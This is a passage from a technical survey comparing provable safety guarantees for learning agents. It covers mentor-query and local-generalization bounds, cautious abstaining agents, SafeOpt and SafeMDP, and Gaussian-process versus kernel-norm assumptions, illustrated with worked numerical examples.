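With K segments, the regret is therefore at most 2LKT/g², and the agent makes at most (D + 4) · g queries. If g is a power of T between T^(1/2) and T, the regret goes to zero as T grows and the number of queries grows sublinearly. The agent doesn't need to know L or K, and the inputs can be fully adversarial, but the proof covers only inputs with a single feature.

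### When actions change what happens next

All these bounds compare the agent and the mentor on the inputs that the agent meets. They therefore don't penalize the agent for earlier choices that led it somewhere terrible, and neither does the comparison for Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent.

Plaut and colleagues (2025) remove this limitation in Markov decision processes that can have irreversible transitions and infinitely many states. They compare the agent's total reward with what the mentor would earn by starting in the same state and following its own path. If the mentor would go to heaven and the agent goes to hell, the agent's regret is T − 1.

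They build the algorithm and its proof in three steps, called *reductions* because each one turns a harder problem into an easier one:

1. *From constant feedback to occasional queries.* Take an ordinary learning algorithm that normally sees the right action after every step, and let it see the mentor's action on only about k random steps out of T. If it would make R(k) mistakes in k steps, its expected total is at most (T/k) · R(k), because the queried steps are a random sample.
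2. *From few mistakes to cheap mistakes.* Add the distance check, so that each mistake adds a risk of at most L · r. Any suitable learning algorithm can take the place of Hedge.
3. *From avoiding catastrophe to earning reward.* Run the same algorithm, unchanged, in the Markov decision process. Its regret there is at most T + 1 times the bound on its total added risk.

The last step requires local generalization for transitions. If the agent copies the mentor's action from a situation at distance r, the probability of ending up in any given set of states must differ by at most L · r from what it would be if the mentor chose the action in the current situation.

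The factor of about T comes from the reward the agent could lose after a mistake. Suppose there is at most a 0.1% chance over the whole run that a borrowed action sends the agent somewhere the mentor wouldn't have gone. Even if the agent earns nothing afterwards, it loses at most T in reward, so its expected loss from such a mistake is at most 0.1% of T. If the chance goes to zero as the horizon grows, so does the expected fraction of reward lost.

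The formal proof splits regret into two parts. One measures how much worse the agent's states are than the mentor's, and the other measures how much worse the agent's actions are in the states it reaches. To bound the first part, the proof treats the probability of reaching a given set of states as a payoff. This works because the catastrophe bound holds for every payoff function that satisfies local generalization.

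With r = T^(−1/(n+1)), the regret is of order L · T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) · (d + 1/σ), up to logarithmic factors. The number of queries grows with the same power of T. In the Littlestone case, the term 1/σ again disappears. Only the transitions, not the rewards, have to satisfy local generalization.

Plaut and colleagues' agent is still judged against the mentor's policy, whereas Kosoy's delegative agent is judged against the best possible policy. Plaut and colleagues' agent doesn't use rewards, so it can't discover that another policy would get more reward than the mentor's.

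In the VC case, the smoothness assumption requires the world to be random enough that no action by the agent makes any small set of next states too likely. The theorem also limits only the average regret over possible runs, so a small chance of a disastrous run remains at any finite horizon.

### Learning without a mentor

Liaw and Plaut study an agent that has nobody to ask for help. At each step, the agent either *abstains* for a reward of 0 or *commits* to an existing policy, which can lose any amount. It sees a noisy reward when it commits and learns nothing when it abstains, so it can only find out where the policy works by trying it.

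Some trials are acceptable because Liaw and Plaut assume that the reward for committing is Lipschitz with constant L and positive at one familiar input, which they place at the origin. The average loss from committing at a distance R from the origin is therefore at most L · R.

Both impossibility theorems use a policy whose reward falls steadily with distance from the origin, r(x) = 1 − L‖x‖. If an algorithm always commits on the first step, its expected regret is at least L times the average distance, minus 1. This is infinite when the average distance is infinite.

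The other theorem adds distance to the Heaven or Hell problem. It puts every input at a distance of T, the number of steps. In one world the reward for committing is 1 everywhere, and in the other it falls with distance as above. An agent that never commits loses T in the first world, and an agent that commits even once loses LT − 1 in the second. The agent can't tell the worlds apart until it commits, so no algorithm can guarantee sublinear regret in both.

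### A trusted region

Liaw and Plaut's algorithm avoids inputs that are too far away and experiments with the rest. It draws a *trusted region* around the origin with a radius of ln T, and divides it into small cubes with sides of length T^(−1/(n+2)). The agent then follows three rules:

- Outside the trusted region, always abstain.
- Inside it, commit unless the evidence shows that committing in this cube is harmful.
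- Once the evidence shows this, abstain in that cube for good.

The agent averages the rewards from its earlier commits in the cube, then adds one margin for noise and another for how much the reward can vary within the cube. If the result is still negative, the agent stops committing there.

Very bad cubes take few trials to identify. The number of trials needed is roughly proportional to 1 divided by the square of the average loss, so a cube with an average reward of −0.1 takes about 2,500 times as many trials as one with an average of −5. Each trial in the milder cube loses a fiftieth as much on average, so the total loss there is about 50 times as large.

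Let v be the variance parameter of the noise, and let F(R) be the probability that an input is at least a distance R from the origin. If the inputs are independent draws from a fixed distribution, the expected regret is of order

(L + v) · T^((n+1)/(n+2)) · (ln T)^(n+1) + T · F(ln T).

The first term is the loss from experimenting inside the trusted region, and the second is the reward the agent may miss by abstaining outside it. For any fixed distribution, F(ln T) goes to zero as T grows, so total regret is sublinear. If every input is at distance T, F(ln T) is 1 and the bound becomes linear, as the impossibility theorem requires.

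Unlike the versions with a mentor, this algorithm needs to know L. It uses L and the amount of noise to decide when a cube is harmful. If the estimate of L is too low, the agent gives up on cubes too early, which wastes reward. If it is too high, the agent keeps committing in harmful cubes for longer. Liaw and Plaut list the need to know L as a limitation. A standard technique can remove the need to know T, but they leave the case of unknown L and noise level to future work.

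### Testing caution in simulations

Liaw and Plaut ran small simulations with one feature and up to 500,000 steps, repeating each run 10 times. They drew inputs from a Gaussian distribution, where extreme values are very rare, or from a Cauchy distribution, where they are common. The reward for committing was either 1 for every input or 1 minus the input's distance from the origin. They compared their algorithm with always committing, always abstaining, and a standard algorithm that explores without regard to distance.

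| Reward for committing | Inputs | Standard algorithm | Cautious algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 everywhere | Gaussian or Cauchy | Performed well | Performed well |
| Falls with distance | Gaussian | Performed well | Performed well |
| Falls with distance | Cauchy | Very high regret | Performed well |

Liaw and Plaut offer the simulations as an illustration rather than a rigorous test. Always abstaining did badly when committing was good everywhere. When the reward fell with distance from the origin, always committing did badly, and always abstaining still had linear regret because it missed the rewards near it. The standard algorithm failed only when distant inputs were both dangerous and common.

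Caution makes the agent miss rewards on the Cauchy inputs. With 500,000 steps, the trusted region has a radius of about 13, and about 5% of inputs fall outside it. The agent abstains on all of these, even when committing would earn 1 every time.

When the reward falls with distance, a single trial near the edge of the trusted region loses about 12. This is small compared with 500,000 steps of reward, but the algorithm would run the same trial even if a loss of 12 meant someone's death. The region's radius also grows with the horizon, so an agent with a longer run accepts larger losses. Liaw and Plaut acknowledge that no error in their model is irreparable at every horizon, because a long enough run can make up for any finite loss. They suggest studying traps instead, where more time doesn't help.

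## How does a bound on a kernel norm differ from a prior over functions?

A Lipschitz constant limits how fast risk can change at its steepest point, whereas a *kernel norm* measures the roughness of the whole function with one number. A second family of smoothness guarantees relies on a bound on this norm. The algorithms in this family also use a *Gaussian process*, a probability distribution over functions that looks just like a Bayesian agent's prior. Researchers can therefore analyse the same algorithm either by treating the distribution as a real prior or by assuming only that the norm is bounded.

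### Kernels and the kernel norm

A *kernel* k(x, x′) measures how similar two inputs are. A common choice is the squared-exponential kernel,

k(x, x′) = exp(−|x − x′|² / 2ℓ²),

which is 1 for identical inputs and falls towards 0 once they are much further apart than the length scale ℓ.

Every kernel defines a set of functions and a norm ‖f‖ on that set. *Gaussian Processes and Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces* (Kanagawa, Hennig and colleagues, 2025) builds the set from weighted sums of similarities to fixed points, f(x) = Σ cᵢ k(x, xᵢ). The squared norm of such a sum is Σ cᵢcⱼ k(xᵢ, xⱼ). Including the limits of these sums gives the full set, called the reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS), and many papers call ‖f‖ the "RKHS norm".

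The norm is easiest to picture for the kernel min(x, x′) on inputs between 0 and 1. All functions in its set start at f(0) = 0, and

‖f‖² = ∫ f′(x)² dx.

Suppose x is the position of a valve and f(x) is the change in a tank's pressure compared with the closed position. If the pressure rises steadily to 1, the slope is 1 everywhere and the norm is 1. If it rises to 1 over the first tenth of the range and then stays flat, the slope is 10 over that tenth, so the norm is √(100 × 0.1) = √10, or about 3.2. A sudden jump has an infinite norm. If the pressure rises by only 0.1 over a hundredth of the range and is flat elsewhere, the Lipschitz constant is 10, the same as for the second curve, but the norm is only 1 because the norm also depends on how long the steep part lasts.

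A bound on the norm also limits the change between any two inputs:

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ ‖f‖ · √(k(x, x) + k(x′, x′) − 2k(x, x′)).

For the squared-exponential kernel, the right-hand side is at most ‖f‖ · |x − x′|/ℓ, so a norm of at most B implies a Lipschitz constant of at most B/ℓ. But a Lipschitz function can have an infinite norm. A Lipschitz curve with a single kink is one example, because every function with a finite norm under this kernel is infinitely differentiable.

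### Gaussian processes

A Gaussian process is a random function whose values at any finite list of inputs follow a joint normal distribution. The kernel gives the covariance between the values at two inputs, and the mean is usually zero. With the kernel min(x, x′), the process is Brownian motion, the limit of a random walk with ever smaller steps. With the squared-exponential kernel, the draws are smooth curves that vary over distances of about ℓ.

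Given some measurements, the process yields a best estimate μ(x) and a standard deviation σ(x) at every input. After one measurement y at x₀, with noise variance s²,

μ(x) = k(x, x₀) · y / (k(x₀, x₀) + s²),

σ²(x) = k(x, x) − k(x, x₀)² / (k(x₀, x₀) + s²).

Suppose an engineer is tuning one setting, x, of a drone's controller. The unknown function f(x) is the safety margin in flight, and x is safe if f(x) is at least 0. The engineer uses the squared-exponential kernel with ℓ = 1 and measures a margin of 2 at x = 0, with a noise level of 0.1. The estimated margin is then 1.89 at x = 0.3, with a standard deviation of 0.31, and 1.20 at x = 1, with a standard deviation of 0.80.

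### Growing a safe set

*SafeOpt*, which Sui and colleagues introduced in 2015, looks for the best setting while trying to avoid every unsafe one. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, describe the method in detail. It starts with a *safe seed*, one or more settings that the designers already know to be safe, and a known Lipschitz constant L. It then repeats these steps:

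1. Compute a confidence band around the estimate, reaching some multiple of σ(x) above and below it.
2. Take the lower end of the band at a setting in the safe set, and subtract L times the distance to a neighbour. If the result is still above the safety threshold, add the neighbour to the safe set.
3. Within the safe set, find the settings that might be the best one, or that might enlarge the set if they turned out well.
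4. Try the most uncertain of these and measure the result.

SafeOpt never reaches good settings that lie beyond a stretch of dangerous ones, so its goal is the best setting it can reach safely from the seed.

Neighbours can be certified without the Lipschitz constant. In *Information-Theoretic Safe Bayesian Optimization*, Bottero, Luis and colleagues (2024) accept every setting where the lower end of the band is above the threshold. They regard the constant as an extra quantity that is hard to tune. In *Safe Guaranteed Exploration for Non-linear Systems*, Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues (2024) also start from the band alone, but when a Lipschitz bound is available, they use it to enlarge the safe region.

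SafeOpt has no mentor. It starts with the safe seed and the smoothness assumption, and learns by measuring the margin directly. Plaut and colleagues' agents can't do this because they never observe their risk. SafeOpt therefore suits dangers that show up as a shrinking margin before they do any damage, and would be of no use if measurements could only show whether the system had been destroyed.

### Keeping a way back

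The engineer can jump from one setting to any other, but a robot has to travel, and a safe place may have no safe exit. Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016), in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, extend SafeOpt to this case. Their algorithm, *SafeMDP*, knows where each action leads but not which states are safe. It enters a new state only if all of the following hold:

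- The confidence band and the Lipschitz constant certify the state as safe.
- The agent can reach it in one step from the states it has already accepted.
- From there, a path through certified states leads back to the accepted ones.

The last condition keeps the agent out of traps. It depends on knowing the transitions, which Kosoy's delegative agent has to learn. If the smoothness assumptions hold and the band is wide enough, with probability at least 1 − δ the agent never visits an unsafe state. It also finds the whole region it can safely reach and return from, up to a chosen accuracy, after a finite number of measurements.

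Turchetta and colleagues tested SafeMDP with a simulated rover on a height map of a 120 by 70 metre area of Mars. The rover could climb slopes of up to 30°, and the algorithm aimed to stay below 25°. It explored over 80% of the safely reachable area in 525 iterations and stayed out of a crater that the rover couldn't have left. A version without the return condition soon got stuck. A version without the safety condition crossed the crater's edge and eventually attempted an unsafe action, as did a rover that moved at random.

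The experiment used a band of 1.4 standard deviations on each side, much narrower than the theorem requires. If the terrain were a draw from the process, a step that barely passed the check would be steeper than 25° about 8% of the time. Turchetta and colleagues chose this width because the theorem's band is very conservative.

Prajapat and colleagues extend the idea of a guaranteed way back from grids to continuous systems such as cars. Their method still needs known dynamics, a safe starting region and a bound on the kernel norm. Unlike the bound for SafeMDP, their limit on the number of measurements doesn't depend on how finely the designers divide the space.

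### One band, two analyses

All these guarantees depend on the width of the band. Srinivas, Kakade and colleagues (2009), in *Gaussian Process Optimization in the Bandit Setting*, worked it out for an algorithm that always tries the input where the upper end of the band is highest. That algorithm ignores safety, but SafeOpt and SafeMDP took their bands from its analysis. The band at step t is

μ(x) ± √βₜ · σ(x),

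and Srinivas and colleagues give a value of βₜ for each of two assumptions.

*The function is a draw from the process.* If there are |D| possible inputs and the noise is normal,

βₜ = 2 ln( |D| t² π² / 6δ ).

This follows from adding up failure probabilities. A normal variable lands more than √β standard deviations from its mean with probability at most exp(−β/2), which here equals 6δ/(π²t²|D|). Summing this bound over all inputs and steps gives δ. For a continuous range of inputs, a similar result holds if the kernel is smooth enough to make very steep draws rare.

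*The function is fixed and its norm is at most B.* In this case,

βₜ = 2B² + 300 γₜ ln³(t/δ).

Here γₜ is the *maximum information gain*, the most that t measurements could reveal about the function. It grows faster for rougher kernels. The noise no longer has to be normal, but it must be bounded and have mean zero given the past. The proof first bounds the error at x by σ(x) times a distance between the estimate and the true function. It then uses a martingale inequality to show that the noise rarely pushes this distance above √βₜ. The proofs for the Bayesian agents also use a martingale, but it tracks the posterior of the true hypothesis rather than accumulated noise.

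The constant 300 makes the second band enormous. Fiedler and colleagues point out that an older result by Abbasi-Yadkori gives a far tighter one. When the noise model is accurate, it replaces √βₜ with

B + √(2Iₜ + 2 ln(1/δ)),

where Iₜ is the information in the measurements actually made.

The drone example shows the difference. Suppose there are 1,000 possible settings, δ is 1% and B is 3. These are the results after the single measurement at setting 0, with only the band used to certify settings.

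| Assumption | Source of the width | Standard deviations on each side | Farthest safe setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draw from the process | Srinivas and colleagues | 5.2 | About 0.35 |
| Norm at most 3 | Srinivas and colleagues | Over 300 | None beyond the seed |
| Norm at most 3 | Fiedler and colleagues | 6.7 | About 0.27 |

With the tighter result, the two assumptions give similar bands. In this example, a norm of at most 3 also implies a Lipschitz constant of 3. Applied from the lower end of the band at the seed, that constant certifies settings up to about 0.44, so adding a Lipschitz step can help.

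### What "with high probability" means

The two guarantees can have the same δ and still mean different things. If the function is drawn from the process, the probability is over both the function and the noise. If 10,000 drones have margins drawn independently from the process and δ = 1%, the band fails for at most about 100 of them, but those could be drones with unusual margins, for which the band fails every time.

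If the function is fixed, the probability covers only the noise. For each drone whose margin has a norm of at most B, the band would fail in at most about 100 of 10,000 repetitions of the whole experiment.

Suppose the drone's true margin falls from 2 at setting 0 to 0 at setting 0.3, and is negative just beyond. Given the measurement, the process assigns a probability below one in a billion to a margin that low at setting 0.3. The prior-based guarantee need not cover a function this unlikely. An agent that relied on that guarantee would accept settings up to 0.35 in nearly every repetition, and could crash the drone on its next flight.

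Any function with these two values has a norm of at least 6.8, so the guarantee for B = 3 doesn't cover it either. With B = 7, the band would extend 10.7 standard deviations on each side, so the agent would stop at about 0.15 and take another measurement there. A larger B protects against specific rougher functions, whereas a smaller δ in the prior-based analysis only reduces the share of draws that fail.

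Kanagawa and colleagues show that, when there is no noise, σ(x) equals the largest error the estimate can have at x for any function with a norm of at most 1. If the norm is at most B, the error is therefore never more than B · σ(x). Even without noise, the prior-based guarantee holds only with some probability, because the function itself is random.

### Why neither assumption contains the other

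A draw from the process need not have a finite norm under the same kernel, and a short calculation shows that a Brownian motion path does not. If we divide the range from 0 to 1 into n equal sections, the path moves within each section by a random amount with variance 1/n. A straight line joining the path's endpoints in a section would add n times the square of that movement to ‖f‖², which comes to 1 on average. The n lines together add about n, and the path's own squared norm is at least as large as theirs. Since n can be as large as we like, the path's squared norm is infinite.

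Kanagawa and colleagues give the general result that if a kernel's set of functions has infinitely many dimensions, as it does for the squared-exponential kernel, a draw from the process lies outside the set with probability 1. This is because the draw can be written as a sum of infinitely many independent random components, each of which adds 1 to the squared norm on average.

Neither guarantee implies the other, as Srinivas and colleagues note. A theorem about functions with a norm of at most B does not cover a typical draw from the prior, however large B is. Conversely, the functions with finite norms together have a prior probability of zero, so a theorem that holds for 99% of draws, or even for almost all of them, could fail for every one of these functions.

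A norm bound and a Gaussian process prior can nearly coincide when the space of functions has finitely many dimensions. Under the kernel x · x′, every function is a straight line wx with norm |w|, and the Gaussian process draws w from a standard normal distribution, so the norm is at most 3 in 99.7% of draws.

Even with infinitely many dimensions, the draws may be only slightly too rough to have a finite norm. For the widely used Matérn kernels with d input features, functions with finite norms have about d/2 more derivatives than the draws. Draws from the squared-exponential process are infinitely differentiable and belong to a set slightly larger than that of the finite-norm functions. Kanagawa and colleagues see no contradiction between the two approaches, because functions with finite norms can approximate the draws well. A designer who wants a safety guarantee still has to choose one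 assumption, because the probability of failure means something different under each.

### What a positive prior probability adds

The Bayesian agents with countable lists of hypotheses don't face this choice. If an algorithm fails with probability at most δ, averaged over the prior, and the true world has prior probability w, then the algorithm fails in the true world with probability at most δ/w. The same step turns Kosoy's average regret into a worst-case bound. If w is one in a million, the designers need a δ of one in a hundred million to guarantee a risk of at most 1%, and a δ that small may be hard to achieve.

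Under a typical Gaussian process, every function has a prior probability of zero, just as a normal variable has no chance of equalling exactly 0.3. The true function therefore has no prior mass even if it is among the possible draws, so w is zero and no positive δ is small enough. A bound on the norm instead defines a set of functions, and the guarantee covers all of them.

The norm resembles a prior weight in one respect. At any finite list of inputs, the process gives a set of values a probability density proportional to exp(−‖g‖²/2), where g is the function of lowest norm with those values. Half the squared norm therefore acts somewhat like ln(1/w), and the norm-based band widens as B grows, just as the Bayesian agents' bounds weaken as 1/w grows. But this is a density rather than a probability, so almost every draw is rough even though the smoothest functions have the highest density,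 because there are so many more ways to be rough.

### Realizability without weights

A bound on the norm is also a form of realizability, since it requires the true function to belong to a known set. For most common kernels, functions with finite norms can approximate any continuous function on a bounded range arbitrarily closely. But approximating a sudden jump more closely requires a larger norm, so a fixed bound B always excludes some functions.

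Plaut and colleagues' main theorem on local generalization similarly requires the mentor's policy to belong to a known class. Their algorithm starts with equal weights, but these are part of the method and don't represent beliefs about which policy is likely.

In the drone pilot's case, the class might contain every rule of the form "land up to some wind speed and divert above it". Plaut and colleagues' theorem gives the same bound whether the pilot's limit is 25 km/h or 23.7168 km/h, because the bound depends on the complexity of the whole class and not on the prior probability of the true rule. A Bayesian imitator with a prior that favours simple rules would give the second limit much less weight, so its guarantee would be weaker if that limit were the true one.

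Leaving the truth out of the class can also make the agent keep asking for help. Suppose the pilot also diverts between 10 and 12 km/h, because the rotors vibrate badly at those speeds. No rule in the class diverts at 11 km/h and lands at 20 km/h, so the learner may keep proposing to land at 11 km/h. But the pilot has never landed between 10 and 12 km/h, so once the distance limit r is below 1 km/h, the agent asks for help every time at 11 km/h. It can make mistakes only within r of 10 or 12 km/h, where local generalization keeps them minor.

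The agent stays fairly safe here, but it never stops asking, so its query rate is no longer guaranteed to fall. A conservative imitator whose models all predict a landing at 11 km/h would land without asking.

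## What does each route cost in help requests and remaining risk?

The bounds described so far are hard to compare because some limit queries, others limit regret, and many leave out constants. A small made-up problem that both kinds of agent can solve makes it easier to compare their help requests and remaining risk.

Suppose every situation is a number between 0 and 1, and there are two actions. The mentor takes action 0 below some threshold and action 1 at or above it. The agent faces a million situations and tries to act as the mentor would, without knowing the threshold.

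### Solving it with a list

The first agent has a list of 1,000 candidate thresholds, from 0.001 to 1 in steps of 0.001. If all the remaining thresholds imply the same action, the agent takes it. Otherwise it asks the mentor and crosses off every threshold that implied the wrong action.

If the true threshold is on the list, this agent never makes a mistake. No query removes the true candidate, so whenever the remaining candidates agree, they agree with the mentor. Each query removes at least one candidate, so the agent makes at most 999 queries. An adversary can force all 999 by choosing situations that rule out one candidate at a time. With uniformly random situations, the agent makes only about 13 queries on average, because a typical query removes a large share of the remaining candidates.

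Now suppose the true threshold is 0.3704, between the candidates 0.370 and 0.371. Eventually a situation falls between those two candidates, and the agent asks the mentor. If the situation is 0.3702, the mentor takes action 0, which rules out 0.370 and leaves only 0.371. The agent never asks again, and it takes the wrong action in every situation from 0.3704 up to 0.371. With random situations, that is about 600 mistakes in a million steps.

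Nothing in the agent's design limits the damage from these mistakes. If local generalization happens to hold with L = 2, each mistake adds at most a 0.12% risk of catastrophe, but the total can still reach about 30%. If local generalization doesn't hold, the first mistake could cause a catastrophe.

A longer list helps a lot. With a million candidates, the average number of queries on random situations rises only to about 27, and the agent will usually make no mistakes in a million steps. But there are a thousand times as many candidates to check, and an adversary can force far more queries.

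### Solving it with distances

The second agent, which has no list, finds the nearest situation in which it has asked the mentor. If that situation is at most 0.001 away, the agent copies the mentor's action there, and otherwise it asks the mentor.

The agent's queries are all more than 0.001 apart, so it makes at most 1,000, or about 750 if the situations are random. It can make a mistake only within 0.001 of the threshold. With L = 2, each mistake adds at most 0.2% risk, wherever the threshold is.

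That risk is small per mistake, but it adds up. In the worst case, the agent is wrong in about 1,000 of a million random situations, each mistake adds 0.1% risk on average, and the total chance of catastrophe is about 63%. An adversary who repeatedly puts the agent in the worst situation can raise the total further.

For a safe run of this length, the agent needs finer spacing near the threshold, which the bucket-splitting algorithm by Plaut and colleagues provides. With L = 2, a million steps and an initial bucket length of 1/g, the algorithm has a regret of at most 8,000,000/g² and makes at most 5g queries. To guarantee a regret of at most 1%, g has to be about 28,300, which allows up to 141,000 queries. The agent may therefore ask for help on up to 14% of its steps, but the guarantee holds for any threshold and any sequence of situations.

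Only the first agent uses the fact that the mentor switches actions only once, and this, rather than priors, explains much of the gap between 13 queries and 750. If the mentor takes action 0 at 0.2, the first agent never needs to ask at 0.1. If the second agent also used this fact, it would need about as few queries on random situations as the first, and it would still cope with a threshold of 0.3704.

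### Adding features

With six features instead of one, the second agent has to cover a six-dimensional cube. Dividing it into cells with sides of 0.1 gives a million cells. If the agent asks once at the centre of each, every situation is within about 0.12 of an example, so with L = 2 a mistake can still add a risk of 24%. A mentor who answers one query per second would need about 12 days. Cells with sides of 0.001 would reduce the risk per mistake to about 0.24%, but the mentor would have to answer 10¹⁸ queries, which would take 32 billion years.

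The agent's list of hypotheses grows only if it has to cover more possible rules. If the mentor's rule depends on a single feature, and the agent doesn't know which, 6,000 candidates are enough. But if the rule combines six adjustable weights, each with 1,000 possible values, the list has 10¹⁸ entries. In the best case, each query halves the list, so 60 queries are enough. The agent then needs little help from the mentor, but someone has to find a way to compute with 10¹⁸ hypotheses.

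### The smoothness bounds at a million steps

Ignoring constants and logarithms, the 2024 regret bound for local generalization with n features contains the factor T^(−1/(2n+1)), where T is the number of steps. Over a million steps, this factor is 0.01 with one feature and 0.52 with ten. The corresponding factor for queries is 100,000 with one feature and about 720,000 with ten. With ten features, the agent would have to run for 10⁴² steps to bring the regret factor down to 0.01.

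The 2025 version by Plaut and colleagues balances help requests against risk slightly differently. Its query factor is about 32,000 with one feature and 534,000 with ten. Its factor for the added risk of catastrophe is 0.03 with one feature and 0.53 with ten. Plaut and colleagues describe their bounds as "only barely sublinear" when there are many features.

Even the figures for one feature are optimistic, because they omit constants and logarithms. The lemmas in the 2024 paper are explicit enough to show this for the threshold problem with 1,000 candidates. The agent makes random checks on 10% of its steps and acts alone only within 0.0001 of a matching example. The proof allows about 1,400 mistakes, each adding at most 0.02% risk, so the bound on regret is about 28%, not 1%.

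The logarithmic factors weaken the bound more for the agent that abstains instead of asking. Liaw and Plaut note that this bound grows exponentially with the number of features and is most meaningful when there are few. With one feature and a million steps, the power of T in the bound's first term is 10,000 and the logarithmic factor is about 190. Their product allows a regret of about 1.9 million even if every other factor is 1, while an agent that always abstained would lose at most one million.

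### The prior-based bounds

The conservative imitator's query bound looks far worse. In the restaurant problem there are 17 possible actions, the true policy has a prior of 1/531,441 if all the models start out equally likely, and α is 10⁻¹⁴. Putting these values into the theorem gives

17 × 10⁴² × (24 × 531,441 + 12) ≈ 2 × 10⁵⁰.

This is a limit on the sum of the cubed query probabilities. The run had 32,768 steps, so the sum could not have exceeded 32,768 even if the imitator had asked for help at every step. It asked about 487 times.

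The query bound stays very large even with a better prior. Suppose an initial period of mentor-led actions, which Cohen and colleagues also suggest, raised the probability of the true policy to one half. If the designers then accepted a 1% chance that the true policy ever drops out of the top set, the bound would still be about eight billion queries.

The imitator's bound on risk is much more useful, at about five in a billion in the restaurant problem. The designers can make the bound as small as they like by lowering α, but they have no useful guarantee of how often the imitator will then ask for help.

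Kosoy's delegative agent has one useful bound and one that is nearly useless. Suppose ε is 0.1 and η is low enough to keep the chance of dropping the true hypothesis below 1%. If the agent keeps the true hypothesis, the expected number of delegations is at most about 55,000 for 10 hypotheses, 18 million for 1,000 and 36 billion for a million. These limits hold however long the agent runs, so the first two could be informative for a machine that makes billions of decisions.

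The regret bound is nearly useless because the planning horizon it needs grows at least as fast as N⁶. With 1,000 hypotheses, two actions and ε still at 0.1, a worst-case guarantee of 1% takes about 10²⁸ steps, even if the theorem's unknown constant is 1 and recoverable mistakes carry no penalty.

### Computing costs

Prior-based agents have to keep track of every hypothesis. Kosoy's algorithm goes through them all at every step and needs an optimal policy for each. Sometimes the hypotheses have a structure that makes this easier. In the restaurant problem, the 12 unknown probabilities are independent, so the imitator can store 36 numbers instead of 531,441.

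The main algorithm for local generalization also needs a long list, a finite set of policies called a *cover* that stands in for the mentor's policy class. Its running time grows at least in proportion to the size of the cover times the number of steps. For thresholds on a line and a million steps, the cover has at most 410,000 policies. If the mentor's rule divides a ten-dimensional space with a flat boundary, the limit is about 4 × 10⁸⁰. Plaut and colleagues mention techniques that avoid computing the cover explicitly, but leave them to future work.

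In the table, w is the prior on the true policy, w(μ_E) is the prior on the hypothetical world where event E causes a catastrophe, and N is the number of hypotheses.

| Agent | What the proof bounds | Dependence on the assumption | Dependence on n features | Finite-time or asymptotic | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic agent | Chance of causing an unprecedented event | (1 − β)/w(μ_E) | None directly | Risk: whole lifetime. Queries: asymptotic | Infeasible for rich sets of worlds |
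| Conservative imitator | Chance of losing the true policy, and the sum of cubed query probabilities | Risk: α/w. Queries: about 1/(α³w) | None directly | Whole lifetime, explicit constants | Grows with the list unless it has structure |
| Delegative agent | Regret against the best policy, and delegations | Worst-case regret: N^(3/2). Delegations: N ln N at fixed risk | None directly | Finite horizon | All N hypotheses at every step |
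| Local generalization, main algorithm | Added chance of catastrophe, and expected queries | Risk proportional to L | Risk: T^(−1/(2n+1)). Queries: T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)) | Finite horizon, constants mostly omitted | Every policy in the cover |
| Local generalization, buckets | Added chance of catastrophe, and queries | Risk proportional to L and to the number of segments | One feature only | Finite horizon, explicit constants | Low |
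| Abstaining agent | Regret, with no queries | Proportional to L plus the noise | T^((n+1)/(n+2)), times (ln T)^(n+1) | Finite horizon, constants omitted | One average per cube visited |

### Loose proofs and hard problems

An algorithm with a huge bound can still perform well. On the threshold problem, with equal priors and α = 10⁻⁵, the conservative imitator behaves exactly like the first agent, asking when the surviving candidates disagree and acting alone when they agree. Its query probability is always 0 or 1, so cubing it changes nothing, and the sum in the theorem is the number of queries. The theorem's upper bound on that number is about 5 × 10¹⁹, but the true maximum is 999.

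The algorithm is therefore fine on this problem, but the proven bound is loose. Cohen and colleagues call the cubic dependence on α unfortunate. They found only one fairly roundabout way to prove a bound and don't know whether a better one exists.

The smoothness results' query bounds are also somewhat loose. They limit the expected number of queries, but a mentor who can answer only a fixed number may want a hard cap. Plaut and colleagues prove that an agent can stop asking at some cap and its regret will still go to zero. If the expected number is 100,000 in a million steps, their argument sets the cap at about 316,000 and gives the agent a chance of up to 32% of reaching it. But most of the queries are independent random checks, and the number of checks would almost never exceed 102,000.

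Adding features is different, because at least some of the extra help requests come from the problem itself. Suppose there are ten features, a million uniformly random situations and L = 2. Dividing the space into boxes with sides of one third gives 59,049 boxes. Suppose also that the mentor takes action 1 inside one secret box and action 0 everywhere else, and that action 0 inside the box adds a risk of twice the distance to the nearest side. Local generalization can hold here, and the mentor's policy comes from a simple class.

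About 17 situations will fall in the secret box. If the agent takes action 0 in all of them, the probability of a catastrophe is about 40%. Asking in other boxes doesn't reveal where the secret one is, so an agent that has asked in half of the boxes, using nearly 30,000 queries, still faces an average risk of about 20%. With a single feature, the same calculation involves about 1,000 intervals instead of 59,049 boxes.

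A better proof can't remove the need for these queries, although they number well below the 720,000 in the published rate. The possibility of catastrophe alone doesn't explain them either. Plaut and colleagues point out that their 2025 regret bound has the same exponent as an earlier bound by Ortner and Ryabko for worlds where every error is recoverable.

They suggest giving the agent initial data so that it wouldn't have to cover the whole space with queries. In the box example, those data would have to include a situation from the secret box.

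## How hard is it to justify putting prior mass on the truth?

Every prior-based bound gets weaker as the prior probability of the truth shrinks, and at zero it guarantees nothing. Anyone who relies on such a bound must therefore argue that the agent's hypotheses include the truth, and that the truth's prior probability is large enough to make the bound useful.

### Can the list contain the real world?

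The obvious objection is that the agent is part of the world it has to model. A computer in a chemical plant is smaller than the plant, its operators and the weather, so it can't store a full description of them, let alone many such descriptions.

Cohen and Hutter reply with a list of every world that a program can simulate, including worlds with randomness. Programs can be numbered, so the set of these worlds is countable. They call the assumption that the real world belongs to this set "innocuous". A program can also be far smaller than what it generates. For example, a few lines of code can print the digits of pi forever.

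The agent doesn't have to model its own computer either. In *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, Cohen points out that as long as nothing breaches the computer's boundary, a model of the world outside it predicts the agent's observations as well as a model that also includes the computer. The smaller model can then count as the truth. Kosoy similarly treats any breach of this boundary as the destruction of the agent, which makes it another trap to avoid.

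Cohen and Hutter concede that, because the wide list assumes so little, they can't ensure that anyone could compute the posterior over it. If the designers shorten the list until they can compute with it, it may leave out the truth, which was the original objection.

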